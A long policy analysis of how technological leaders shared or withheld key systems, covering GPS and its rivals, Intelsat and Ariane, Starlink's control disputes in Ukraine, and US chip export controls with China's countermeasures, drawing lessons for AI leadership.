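BeiDou began in 1994, so the 1996 missile test cannot have prompted it. The claim that the Americans disrupted GPS during the test is also doubtful. Selective Availability could not target a region, and the Pentagon was not satisfied until early 2000 that it could deny GPS locally. American forces may have used an experimental jammer, since they had been testing local denial for years, but missiles also go astray for ordinary reasons. At most, the evidence supports the view that Chinese officers believed the Americans were responsible and gave BeiDou higher priority as a result.

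Another account in the South China Morning Post links BeiDou to the *Yinhe*, a Chinese cargo ship that the United States tracked in 1993 because it suspected the ship of carrying chemical weapons materials to Iran. Inspectors found none. The 1993 incident fits BeiDou's 1994 start better, but China had already been studying satellite navigation for years.

In India's story, the United States refused to give it GPS data showing where Pakistani troops were during the 1999 war between India and Pakistan in the Kargil district of Kashmir. ThePrint reports this as fact, but GPS cannot show troop positions, because a receiver uses it to find its own position, not anyone else's. India may have asked for the precise military signal or for satellite photographs, and later accounts may have confused that request with one for GPS data on troops. Lele, an Indian defence analyst, has found no official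 public information about any refusal, only a few references in the media.

The timing also weakens the claim that a refusal in 1999 led India to build its own system. The Indian government approved a regional navigation system, now called NavIC, in 2006, and Lele dates its development from around 2010. A country reacting urgently to the refusal would probably have started sooner. Still, Indian journalists and politicians now give the refusal as the reason for NavIC.

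### What free access achieved

Free access made GPS the world's standard. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than four million users when Selective Availability ended. By 2019 the world had over six billion satellite navigation receivers, according to Ellis, although many could also use other systems.

Evidence that it slowed the rivals is much weaker. They took about as long as GPS itself:

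| System | Work began | Global service | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPS | 1973 | 1995 | 22 |
| GLONASS | 1976 | 1996, and again from 2011 | 20 |
| Galileo | 1999 | 2016 | 17 |
| BeiDou | 1994 | 2018 | 24 |

The starting dates are not strictly comparable, since Europe had been discussing a system since 1994 and China at first planned only a regional one. The later builders should also have been faster, because the United States had already shown that the design worked.

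Free GPS probably slowed Galileo by making it hard to finance. The Commission admitted in 1999 that Europe would need public money as long as the American signal was free, because few people would pay for a similar one. It hoped private investors would cover up to €1.5 billion of the deployment, but companies wanted governments to bring Galileo up to the standard of GPS first. Talks with a private consortium collapsed in 2007, and the EU, which still had the same strategic reasons to want its own system, paid for the satellites itself.

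Ending Selective Availability did little to sway governments that had already decided to build their own systems. By the time Bush ruled out its return in September 2007, Europe had been committed to Galileo for five years and China had launched the first satellite of its future global system five months earlier. Ruling it out sooner might have had more effect, at least on the European governments that cared mainly about cost. It would not have satisfied France, or China, which wanted to guide its own missiles.

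Free access seems to have influenced what kind of rivals appeared more than whether they appeared. Foreign builders wanted their signals to work alongside GPS because GPS receivers were already widespread, and the United States welcomed this once it saw it could not stop Galileo. Phones now combine satellites from all four global systems, which makes positions more accurate between tall buildings. Even American U-2 pilots may use foreign signals as a backup if GPS fails.

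The main American loss from this was influence. Pakistan's armed forces have access to BeiDou's restricted military signal, and Saudi Arabia agreed in 2019 to cooperate with China on the system's military uses. Ellis sees BeiDou as a way to make other countries dependent on China. But a government that fears such dependence can still use GPS or Galileo, a choice it did not have in the 1990s.

A leader in AI would find it harder to copy the GPS policy of free access for everyone. A GPS signal costs the same to broadcast whether one receiver or a billion use it, so the United States could serve the whole world for about $500 million a year in 2000. A company that offers access to an AI model has to supply computing power for every user, so free access would be far more expensive to maintain.

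### The systems in 2026

India has had the least success in replacing GPS. A minister told parliament that only four of the eleven satellites India had launched could provide navigation, according to ThePrint. A receiver needs at least four to calculate its position. In 2026 the Indian space agency confirmed that the atomic clock on a first-generation satellite had stopped. The RNT Foundation's *China Has Built A Triad Of Satellites, Towers And Fibre* (2026) mentions reports that India's armed forces have moved away from GPS towards NavIC, India's own system, so they may now rely on a failing service instead of a reliable foreign one.

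Jamming is now a more immediate danger to most users than a US decision to cut them off. Navigation signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a modest transmitter nearby can drown them out. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, aircraft around the Baltic have often lost GPS. Finnair suspended flights to the Estonian city of Tartu for a month in 2024 because of interference that Estonia blamed on Russia.

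Access to several constellations protects a state better against a cutoff by one provider than against jamming. GPS and Galileo broadcast their common civil signal on the same frequency, so one jammer can block both. According to the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, China has prepared for this with radio towers and fibre-optic links that can supply position or time when satellite signals fail.

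## Communications satellites: Intelsat, Ariane and Starlink

In the early 1960s American companies were far ahead in building satellites that could relay telephone calls and television. In 1962 Congress created a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to provide a worldwide service. The United States could have run this service alone, as it later did with GPS, but it invited other countries to share ownership. On 20 August 1964 fifteen countries signed an agreement to set up Intelsat, a consortium that would run a single global network, and eleven of the signatures took effect at once, according to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

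### How Intelsat divided ownership and votes

Each member paid a fixed share of the satellites' estimated $200 million cost and received the same share of ownership and votes. The shares depended on forecasts of how much long-distance traffic each country would send by satellite. Comsat got 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, and Canada 3.75. Comsat also managed the system day to day.

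Comsat could block any decision, but it could not push through the important ones alone. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) required a margin of 12.5 votes above the largest member's holding for budgets, big contracts and the choice of satellite. For some of these decisions, the margin fell to 8.5 after sixty days without agreement. Britain's 8.4 votes were too few to meet even that, so Comsat always needed at least two partners. The treaty also limited later members to a combined 17 per cent share, which kept Comsat's share above half however many countries joined.

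Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, but only for Intelsat's own equipment, and the treaty excluded anything to do with rockets. When bids were about equal, Comsat was supposed to spread contracts among members in proportion to their shares, but few bids were, because American firms had a large head start. Around 1970 the United States supplied 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital and received 92 per cent of its spending.

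Other governments probably tolerated these terms because the agreement was temporary. It required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference soon afterwards. Intelsat had 67 members when that conference opened in Washington, according to Comsat (1969). By then the Europeans were developing their own communications satellites, partly to strengthen their bargaining position in the talks. Members signed the resulting agreement in August 1971, and it came into force in February 1973. Its text is in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981).

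| | 1964 agreement | 1971 agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comsat's votes | 61 per cent at first, and always more than half | In line with its use of the system, up to 40 per cent |
| Who could block a major decision | Comsat alone | Comsat with at least three other governors |
| Management | Comsat | Comsat under contract until 1979, then a director general whom the members appointed |
| Small members | A seat on the committee only with 1.5 per cent of the shares, alone or in a group | One vote each in an assembly of governments, and a chance for groups of five neighbours to claim a seat on the board |
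| Separate systems | Members aimed at a single global system | Members could build their own after consulting Intelsat |

The United States therefore gave up its veto, something it never offered to do with the bomb or GPS. It lost little, because Intelsat still bought mostly American satellites and Comsat remained the largest shareholder.

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat because it made so few international calls that its share would have been tiny, and because an American company would have managed the satellites. In November 1971 it founded Intersputnik with eight allies, including Poland, Cuba and Mongolia, and each member had one vote. Few other countries were attracted by the equal votes, since Intelsat reached far more of the places people wanted to call. Communist China joined Intelsat in 1977, and the Soviet Union joined in 1991.

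Intelsat kept almost all its members. The United Nations' list of parties, published in 1981, records one withdrawal, by Taiwan in 1976, shortly before Beijing joined. Members stayed partly because they shared ownership, but also because in the 1960s most had no other way to get satellite service and would have had to go back to cables and short-wave radio. Membership did not stop them from building their own systems. Indonesia launched a national satellite in 1976, and European and Arab governments set up regional organisations in the same decade. In 1984 the United States decided to let American companies compete with Intelsat, and in 2001 the members turned it into a private company. Intelsat was still the most successful attempt by a technological leader to share control, and some writers on AI now propose copying it.

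### Symphonie and the decision to build Ariane

While Washington shared Intelsat, it also made it harder for anyone to build a competitor. In September 1965 President Johnson approved a directive telling agencies not to give other countries help that would significantly encourage separate communications satellites. Any country that wanted American satellite or rocket technology had to promise in writing to follow Intelsat's rules.

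France and West Germany tested this policy. In 1967 they merged two national projects into Symphonie, an experimental communications satellite, and the next year they asked NASA to launch two Symphonie satellites. NASA agreed in October 1968 to do so for a fee, if both sides agreed that the project was experimental. The directors of Symphonie concluded that the United States would not launch an operational successor.

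Over the next four years European ministers tried to find out what they would be allowed to launch. In October 1970 the State Department wrote that the United States would launch a European regional satellite unless Intelsat's members voted against it, which the Europeans took to mean a two-thirds vote. In February 1971 it wrote that two thirds would have to vote in favour. Intelsat had 77 members, so Europe now needed 52 friendly votes instead of 26. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had lobbied for the change. In 1972 Washington also refused to support a European satellite that would serve North Africa and the Middle East as well as Europe.

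In 1966 James Webb, the head of NASA, called the restrictions a political irritant to the Europeans. His colleague Arnold Frutkin warned that Europe might redirect its whole space effort towards competing with the United States. President Johnson loosened the rules slightly in 1967, but the economic troubles of the early 1970s strengthened those who wanted to protect American industry.

ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* attributes Europe's resolve to build its own rocket to the American refusal to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause". Ministers of ten countries approved the rocket in Brussels on 31 July 1973. ArianeGroup makes the rocket, so it has an interest in a heroic story. But Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* reports that Hubert Curien, who headed both the French and the European space agencies, said Symphonie helped to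 bring about Ariane. André Lebeau, another former head of the French agency, thought Europe would never have approved Ariane if the United States had sold the two launches without special conditions.

France wanted an independent launcher before Symphonie existed. European governments had been developing the Europa rocket since the early 1960s, but abandoned it in April 1973 after repeated failures. Britain thought it cheaper to rely on American rockets, and West Germany had lost its enthusiasm after a Europa rocket failed in November 1971. Ministers reached agreement in 1973 through a trade in which France got Ariane, West Germany got a laboratory to fly on the American space shuttle, and Britain got a maritime communications satellite. France's ambition predated the American conditions, but they gave it its best argument for persuading partners who would otherwise have bought launches from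 NASA. Lebeau's claim is plausible because the vote nearly failed.

In the short run, the condition achieved what the United States wanted. France and West Germany accepted it in June 1974, NASA launched the first Symphonie that December, and the satellites never earned money.

Ariane then took much of the market that the condition was meant to protect. In Via Satellite (2026), a founder of Arianespace, the company that sold the launches, recalls that Intelsat's first order, won in 1977, made his plan for a commercial launch company credible. Washington had cited Intelsat's interests when it restricted European satellites, yet Intelsat became an early customer of the European rocket. Ariane first flew in December 1979, and by the mid-1990s it had more than half of the world's commercial launches.

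American mistakes helped Ariane. The United States had planned to replace its ordinary rockets with the space shuttle, but after the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, President Reagan took most commercial satellites off the shuttle. Ariane's builders had chosen a simple, reliable design and were ready to take the customers.

Ariane lost its lead in the 2010s to SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, which cut prices by landing and reusing its boosters. Europe's position worsened in 2022, when Russia withdrew its Soyuz rockets and the smaller European rocket Vega C failed in December on its first commercial flight. Dubois's *Vega And Ariane 6 Woes Drive European Space Launch Crisis* discusses these setbacks alongside the Symphonie affair. The last Ariane 5 flew in July 2023, a year before the first Ariane 6. In 2024 Europe paid SpaceX to launch satellites for Galileo, the navigation system it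 had built to avoid depending on the Americans.

### Starlink and the question of who controls it

SpaceX also runs Starlink, a network of satellites in low orbit that supplies internet access to small dishes on the ground. Telecompaper's *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth* reports that it had 11,100 satellites in orbit and 13.6 million subscribers at the end of September 2026, up from 12 million three months earlier. Starlink's *Progress 2025* reports that the company entered more than 35 new markets in 2025. No other operator is close to this size. Governments that use Starlink are customers and have no shares or votes in it.

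Ukraine depends on Starlink more than any other country. Its forces have used it, mainly for communications, since the Russian invasion of February 2022. In September 2022 Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet, which showed that one businessman could decide whether an operation went ahead.

SpaceX also provides Starshield, a military version of Starlink. Mukhina (2026) explains in *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the US government* why Ukraine needs both. An ordinary Starlink terminal on a drone stops working above about 160 kilometres an hour, which is too slow for some missions, so faster drones need Starshield. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser, puts the limit as low as 70 kilometres an hour.

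On 14 October 2026, Beskrestnov and others complained that SpaceX had restricted terminals at the front without warning (Meduza, *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning*, 2026). Ukrainian drones using Starshield lost their connection at high speed. This hampered strikes on Russian depots and command posts up to 200 kilometres behind the front and disrupted air defences during daily Russian attacks.

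Nobody admitted to limiting Ukraine's access to Starshield. Musk replied the same day that the US government owned and controlled the system, according to Meduza's *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the U.S. government* (2026). Two days later, Banco and Slattery's *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) cited sources who traced the order to the White House. But people familiar with the matter said Musk had made the decision, according to CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*. President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, denied ordering the change, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Starshield Is "Back" in Ukraine After Reported Service Limits* (2026).

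On 24 October Musk gave another explanation, saying Ukraine had broken Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian network for lethal attacks and that this loophole was now closed. Beskrestnov answered that the existing speed limits already made such attacks impossible beyond the immediate front line. Musk's two explanations are hard to reconcile, because SpaceX enforces the terms of the civilian service, while he had said the government controls the military one. An official may have asked for the limit and Musk may have agreed to it, in which case both sets of sources could be right.

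Accounts also differ on when the episode ended. Ukraine's former defence minister said that SpaceX had restored service for fast-moving terminals on the evening of 14 October. But Gatopoulos (2026), in *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms*, reports that officials said the speed caps ended only on 24 October. SpaceX may have restored some terminals earlier than others.

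Intelsat's members could look up how many votes they needed to change a policy. The European ministers who wanted launches in 1971 disliked the American conditions, but a named official sent them the conditions in letters, and they could bargain over the wording. Ukraine had to bargain with a company that pointed to the government, while the government denied involvement. It also had little to bargain with. *Zelensky adviser slams Musk over claims Ukraine violated Starlink terms* (Cook, 2026) reports that Ukraine has no real alternative to the two services, and quotes Musk's boast that without Starlink the Ukrainian front "would collapse immediately".

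SpaceX has also found it hard to keep its service away from Russia. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) reports that Russian troops were using Starlink for communications by the end of 2023 and began guiding drones with it on a large scale in December 2025. In January 2026 one such drone circled over Kyiv for hours. Since 2 February Ukraine has kept a list of approved terminals, and SpaceX blocks all others in the country. A Russian agent still registered more than a thousand terminals. Khimich concludes that a service anyone can buy cannot reliably exclude military users, so its owner must either restrict civilian sales or accept some abuse.

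### Building alternatives

The European Union and China both decided to build their own networks before the war in Ukraine showed how much an army could depend on Starlink. The European Commission proposed its constellation, IRIS², on 15 February 2022, nine days before the Russian invasion. China applied to international regulators in 2020 for frequencies for Guowang, a planned state-owned network of about 13,000 satellites. Starlink's head start and the scarcity of good orbits and frequencies are enough to explain both plans. The war and the disputes over control probably made the European plan easier to finance.

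IRIS² will have about 290 satellites and cost around €10.6 billion, of which governments will pay more than half. The Commission signed the contract with a group of European satellite operators in December 2024. In January 2026 it began a stopgap service pooling capacity on satellites member states already own, and at that time it aimed to start IRIS² in 2029. Eutelsat, one of the operators, already runs OneWeb, a low-orbit network of some 650 satellites whose customers include governments wary of Musk. Taiwan turned to OneWeb after talks with SpaceX broke down because the company refused to accept a Taiwanese rule that local investors must own most of any such venture. The United States, by contrast, had shared ownership of Intelsat with other countries.

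A company backed by the city of Shanghai runs China's second large project, Qianfan, and plans to launch some 15,000 satellites. It also seeks foreign customers and signed an agreement with Brazil in 2024. At the end of 2025, Guowang and Qianfan each had just over a hundred satellites in orbit. SpaceX added 900 in the third quarter of 2026. China has lacked cheap reusable rockets, so it may take many years to catch up. Europe does not plan to match Starlink's size.

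### Ways to disable Starlink

States that expect to fight an opponent equipped with Starlink have also looked for ways to stop it from working. In 2022 Chinese military researchers published a paper calling for both "soft" methods (interference) and "hard" methods (physical destruction) to disable some of the satellites and disrupt the system that runs them. In 2025 another Chinese team simulated jamming Starlink over Taiwan and estimated that it would take 1,000 to 2,000 airborne jammers. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that the intelligence services of two NATO countries suspected Russia of developing a weapon that would release clouds of small pellets into Starlink's orbits.

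None of this amounts to an attack on the satellites, and the Russian weapon may not exist. Papers and simulations are a normal part of military planning. Still, Intelsat does not seem to have provoked similar planning. Its 1971 treaty barred it from providing specialised services for military purposes, and dozens of governments owned shares in its satellites. Starlink is used to guide weapons in a war and belongs to one company, so an enemy has more reason to attack it and would offend fewer owners by doing so.

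The number of satellites is Starlink's main protection, because an attacker would have to destroy hundreds of them to make much difference. Pellets could do that, but the debris would spread through orbits that Russia and China also use. Some Western specialists doubt that Moscow would accept the damage to its own satellites and China's space station.

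## Chip export controls and China's countermeasures

China may eventually have enough reusable rockets to catch up with Starlink, but the United States has deliberately obstructed its access to the best AI chips by spending years persuading or compelling the few companies that can make them not to supply China.

The American company Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run AI models. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan and combines them with fast memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea or Micron in the United States. TSMC prints the finest circuits with ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. A chip factory also needs hundreds of other machines to deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material. The six largest toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron and Advantest in Japan, and ASML, according to *The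 True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, dominate the software for designing chips.

No single country owns this whole chain, but American law reaches most of it. Suppliers need a licence to send American goods to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department's foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to certain goods that foreign companies make with American tools or software. Every advanced chip factory uses such tools or software, so TSMC needs American permission to make a restricted chip for a Chinese customer. Another rule stops American citizens and residents from helping advanced Chinese chip factories, even if they work for a foreign employer. With ASML, Washington has relied more on pressing the Dutch government to refuse licences.

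### From Huawei to the H200

In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped most of its business within weeks and recovered only because Trump lifted the ban that summer. In May 2019 the department put Huawei, a much larger Chinese company, on the Entity List. Huawei could still buy the chips TSMC made for it until 2020, when the department applied the foreign direct product rule to them. In July 2019 the Dutch government, at American urging, cancelled a licence to export an EUV machine to SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer. SMIC went onto the Entity List in December 2020.

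Those measures targeted particular companies, but on 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China as a whole. Japan and the Netherlands later adopted partly similar rules. Three weeks before the American rules, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had explained that the United States had once been content to stay a couple of generations ahead but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Nvidia designed slower chips for the Chinese market. When the Commerce Department banned those in October 2023, Nvidia designed an even slower one, the H20. In December 2024 the department restricted the fast memory that Chinese AI chips also need.

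American policy then swung back and forth. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. After companies and allies protested, the Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The administration also blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, allowed them again in July, and demanded 15 per cent of the revenue in August. In December Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Nvidia had to bring these chips from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collected a 25 per cent import tariff before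 they went on to China.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider, case by case, applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, pressed his staff to work faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached the mainland or Hong Kong.

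By then the Chinese government was holding up the deliveries. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first chips, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). In early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them.

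Kress said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia was quoting about $27,000 a chip at the end of 2025, and at that price $2.4 billion buys roughly 90,000 chips, far fewer than the reported stockpile of 600,000. Either the stockpile is smaller than the two people believed or Nvidia had not yet counted most of it as sold.

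The day before Kress spoke, the Commerce Department had closed another route, in which Chinese companies rent Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. Under the new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned buyers. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls described the purpose as closing a way around existing restrictions (BIS 2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, was more direct, saying that the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*,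 2026).

### What China had already planned

The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before Washington imposed broad export controls. A 2006 national science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In 2014 the government created a state investment fund, the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. The Made in China 2025 industrial plan followed in 2015, with a technical roadmap that set targets for each kind of equipment. Chinese companies were to supply 30 per cent of the tools for chips of the 14 to 20 nanometre class (smaller numbers mean finer circuits) by 2025 and to build an EUV machine by 2030. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the October 2022 controls.

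The ban on ZTE made a deep impression in Beijing. Pony Ma, the chairman of Tencent, said the following month that China could not compete without its own chips and operating systems, however advanced its mobile payments were. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time to remove American technology from YMTC's factories. YMTC was under no significant American controls at the time but acted because it expected them. A leading state can therefore prompt companies to replace its technology before it restricts them.

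State funding also grew. A second Big Fund opened in October 2019 with 204 billion yuan and a third in May 2024 with 344 billion. The controls may have prompted the larger funds, but Beijing was far behind its own targets and would probably have spent more anyway, so the amounts alone don't show whether the controls had an effect.

### Did the controls speed China up?

The argument that export controls have sped up China's self-reliance in chips rests mainly on their effect on customers. For decades the government pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and tools, and they resisted because foreign ones were better. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026) argues that the controls gave these companies a reason to use Chinese suppliers, as protection against being cut off from foreign ones. Toolmakers also learn a great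 deal from the factories that use their machines, so more customers should lead to better machines. The article concludes that the controls have "clearly accelerated" self-reliance and may be achieving what decades of industrial policy could not.

Chinese makers of chipmaking tools had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls tightened, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, above the government's target of 30 per cent. Their share is now 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition. However, domestic production of all kinds of chips covered only about 30 per cent of Chinese consumption in 2025, against a target of 70 per cent and after an estimated $150 billion of public funding.

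CSIS warned in its 2024 study that rapid Chinese progress after the chip controls doesn't show that the controls caused it. China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without any American export controls, and it built a formidable electric-car industry with help from Tesla. CSIS accepts that the chip controls made Chinese officials and companies want domestic equipment more, but distinguishes wanting it from being able to produce it.

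Some of the study's figures also don't fit a simple story of acceleration. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very rapidly from 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. One possible explanation is that the controls of 2018 to 2020 alarmed China but still let American experts and component makers help Chinese toolmakers. The controls of 2022 and 2023 ended that help when Beijing's enthusiasm for domestic toolmaking was already close to its maximum. If so, the earlier controls were the worse policy for keeping America's lead. CSIS says the data cannot settle this, because Chinese factories were also stockpiling foreign machines, which would have temporarily reduced demand for domestic ones.

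The 2024 study put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 9.6 per cent in 2023, while Bernstein, an investment research firm, put it at 15 per cent. A jump to 25 per cent within a year would be remarkable, so different ways of counting probably explain part of the rise in the 2026 article. Even so, the share very likely rose quickly after 2023, when the 2024 study's market figures end.

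Nvidia's share of China's data center AI chip market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, and its shipments fell 44% from a year earlier. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, reports these figures from the market research firm IDC.

| Company | Share of China's data-centre AI chips, first half of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 34 per cent (678,000 chips, down 44 per cent in a year) |
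| Huawei | 28 per cent (572,000 chips, up from just over 300,000) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7 per cent |
| Cambricon | 5 per cent |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4 per cent |
| Hygon | 3 per cent |

Nvidia's sales in China fell by about 530,000 chips, and Huawei's grew by roughly half that number. Much of the change in market share came from governments keeping Nvidia out. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) cites American limits on Nvidia's best chips, Beijing's promotion of local ones, and the need for Chinese buyers to get approval for imports. Chip counts also overstate the Chinese makers' position, because their processors are mostly weaker, and leave out the foreign computing power that Chinese firms rent.

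Some of Huawei's chips also contain Taiwanese parts. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into making two million dies for its Ascend AI processors. The newer Ascend 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for a million processors, nearly a year's shipments to the Chinese market at Huawei's 2026 rate. TSMC stopped production when it discovered the fraud. Huawei's output will become a better measure of Chinese manufacturing as that supply runs out.

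SMIC makes advanced chips without EUV by printing the same layer several times with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40 per cent of Huawei's latest AI chips were usable, twice the share of a year earlier. It put TSMC's yield on comparable chips at about 60 per cent. Chinese engineers have built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, reportedly with former ASML staff and parts from old ASML machines, but it is still far from a machine that can run all day in a factory.

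Training a frontier model is the hardest test for Chinese chips, because thousands of them have to work together for weeks without failing. Huawei has trained large language models on its own chips, and in January 2026 Zhipu AI released an image generator that it had trained entirely on them. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models alarmed American investors in early 2025, tried to train a successor on Huawei chips at the urging of officials. It could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia, the Financial Times reported that August. DeepSeek kept Huawei chips for running the finished model, which is an easier job. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found the same division between training and running models a year later. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) claims, without offering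 evidence, that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

High prices are the clearest sign of a chip shortage in China. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the mainland were asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times as much as a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules still allow, with a total list price above $35 billion. They would be unlikely to do this if they had adequate domestic chips.

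The controls most likely sped up China's replacement of foreign chipmaking tools and ordinary chips with its own, while delaying its access to computing power for AI. Whether that was a good trade depends on when the United States most needs its lead. If the next few years are decisive, a shortage of AI chips in China matters more than a stronger Chinese toolmaking industry in 2035. If AI progresses slowly, Washington may have given up lasting leverage over Chinese chip factories for a temporary advantage, and the argument in the 2026 CSIS article looks much stronger.

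Export controls also hurt the leading state's own companies. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani and colleagues, 2024) found that listed American companies whose Chinese customers came under the controls lost about $130 billion in market value, and that their profits and employment fell. These suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers whom the controls did not cover, and the study found no sign that they moved their business to the United States or its allies.

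### Why Beijing turned down chips it once wanted

When the Biden administration banned exports of Nvidia's best chips to China in 2022, Chinese officials condemned the ban as an abuse of export controls. Four years later, they were blocking most deliveries of Nvidia's H200, which Washington had approved. Chinese companies' purchases of the H200 take sales from domestic chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on superior Nvidia hardware.

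The American record also gave Beijing a reason to doubt the supply. The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and permitted them again in July. A data-centre operator that had built its software around Nvidia would have lost its supply and then regained it, with no assurance about the following year. The nuclear suppliers and launch providers of earlier decades had at least attached written conditions to what they sold.

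In July 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the United States would not sell China its best chips, or its second or third best, and that the aim of the sales was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Two weeks later China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in its H20 chip, and officials began discouraging companies from buying it. They may have been planning this anyway, but Lutnick's remarks probably made the chip harder to sell to a government that already feared dependence.

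Beijing has not imposed a complete boycott of American chips. Several large internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, according to AsiaOne. In July The Information reported that officials were offering limited quotas for training and wanted companies to run models on Chinese processors. The government is rationing American chips for training, where China has no good substitute, and reserving the rest of the market for its own manufacturers. This slows Chinese AI companies somewhat, which suggests that Beijing takes the risk of another cutoff seriously.

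### China's own chokepoint

Rare earths are seventeen metals that manufacturers use in small amounts, above all in the strong permanent magnets inside electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. They are not especially scarce, but separating them is difficult and polluting, and China does about nine tenths of both the refining and the magnet making. China had already restricted other minerals. In December 2024, the day after Washington limited sales of fast memory, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons.

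On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require licences to export seven rare earths, and the magnets that contain them, to any country. Officials approved applications slowly, and by early June they had granted only about a quarter of the hundreds of licences that European car suppliers had requested. China's magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year before. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week, Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan, and European parts suppliers shut down several production lines.

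China's restrictions on magnet exports had an effect much faster than the American chip controls did. A Chinese AI company without new chips can keep using its old ones or rent some abroad, but a car factory stops when it runs out of a magnet worth a few dollars. Most manufacturers held only weeks of stock.

| Date | American step | Chinese step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs and blocks the H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths and for magnets |
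| May and June 2025 | Stops sales of chip-design software to China | Agrees to speed up licences at talks in London |
| July 2025 | Allows design software and the H20 again | Questions Nvidia about the H20's security |
| September and October 2025 | Extends the Entity List to subsidiaries | Announces worldwide rules on goods containing Chinese rare earths |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiaries rule for a year | Suspends the worldwide rules for a year |
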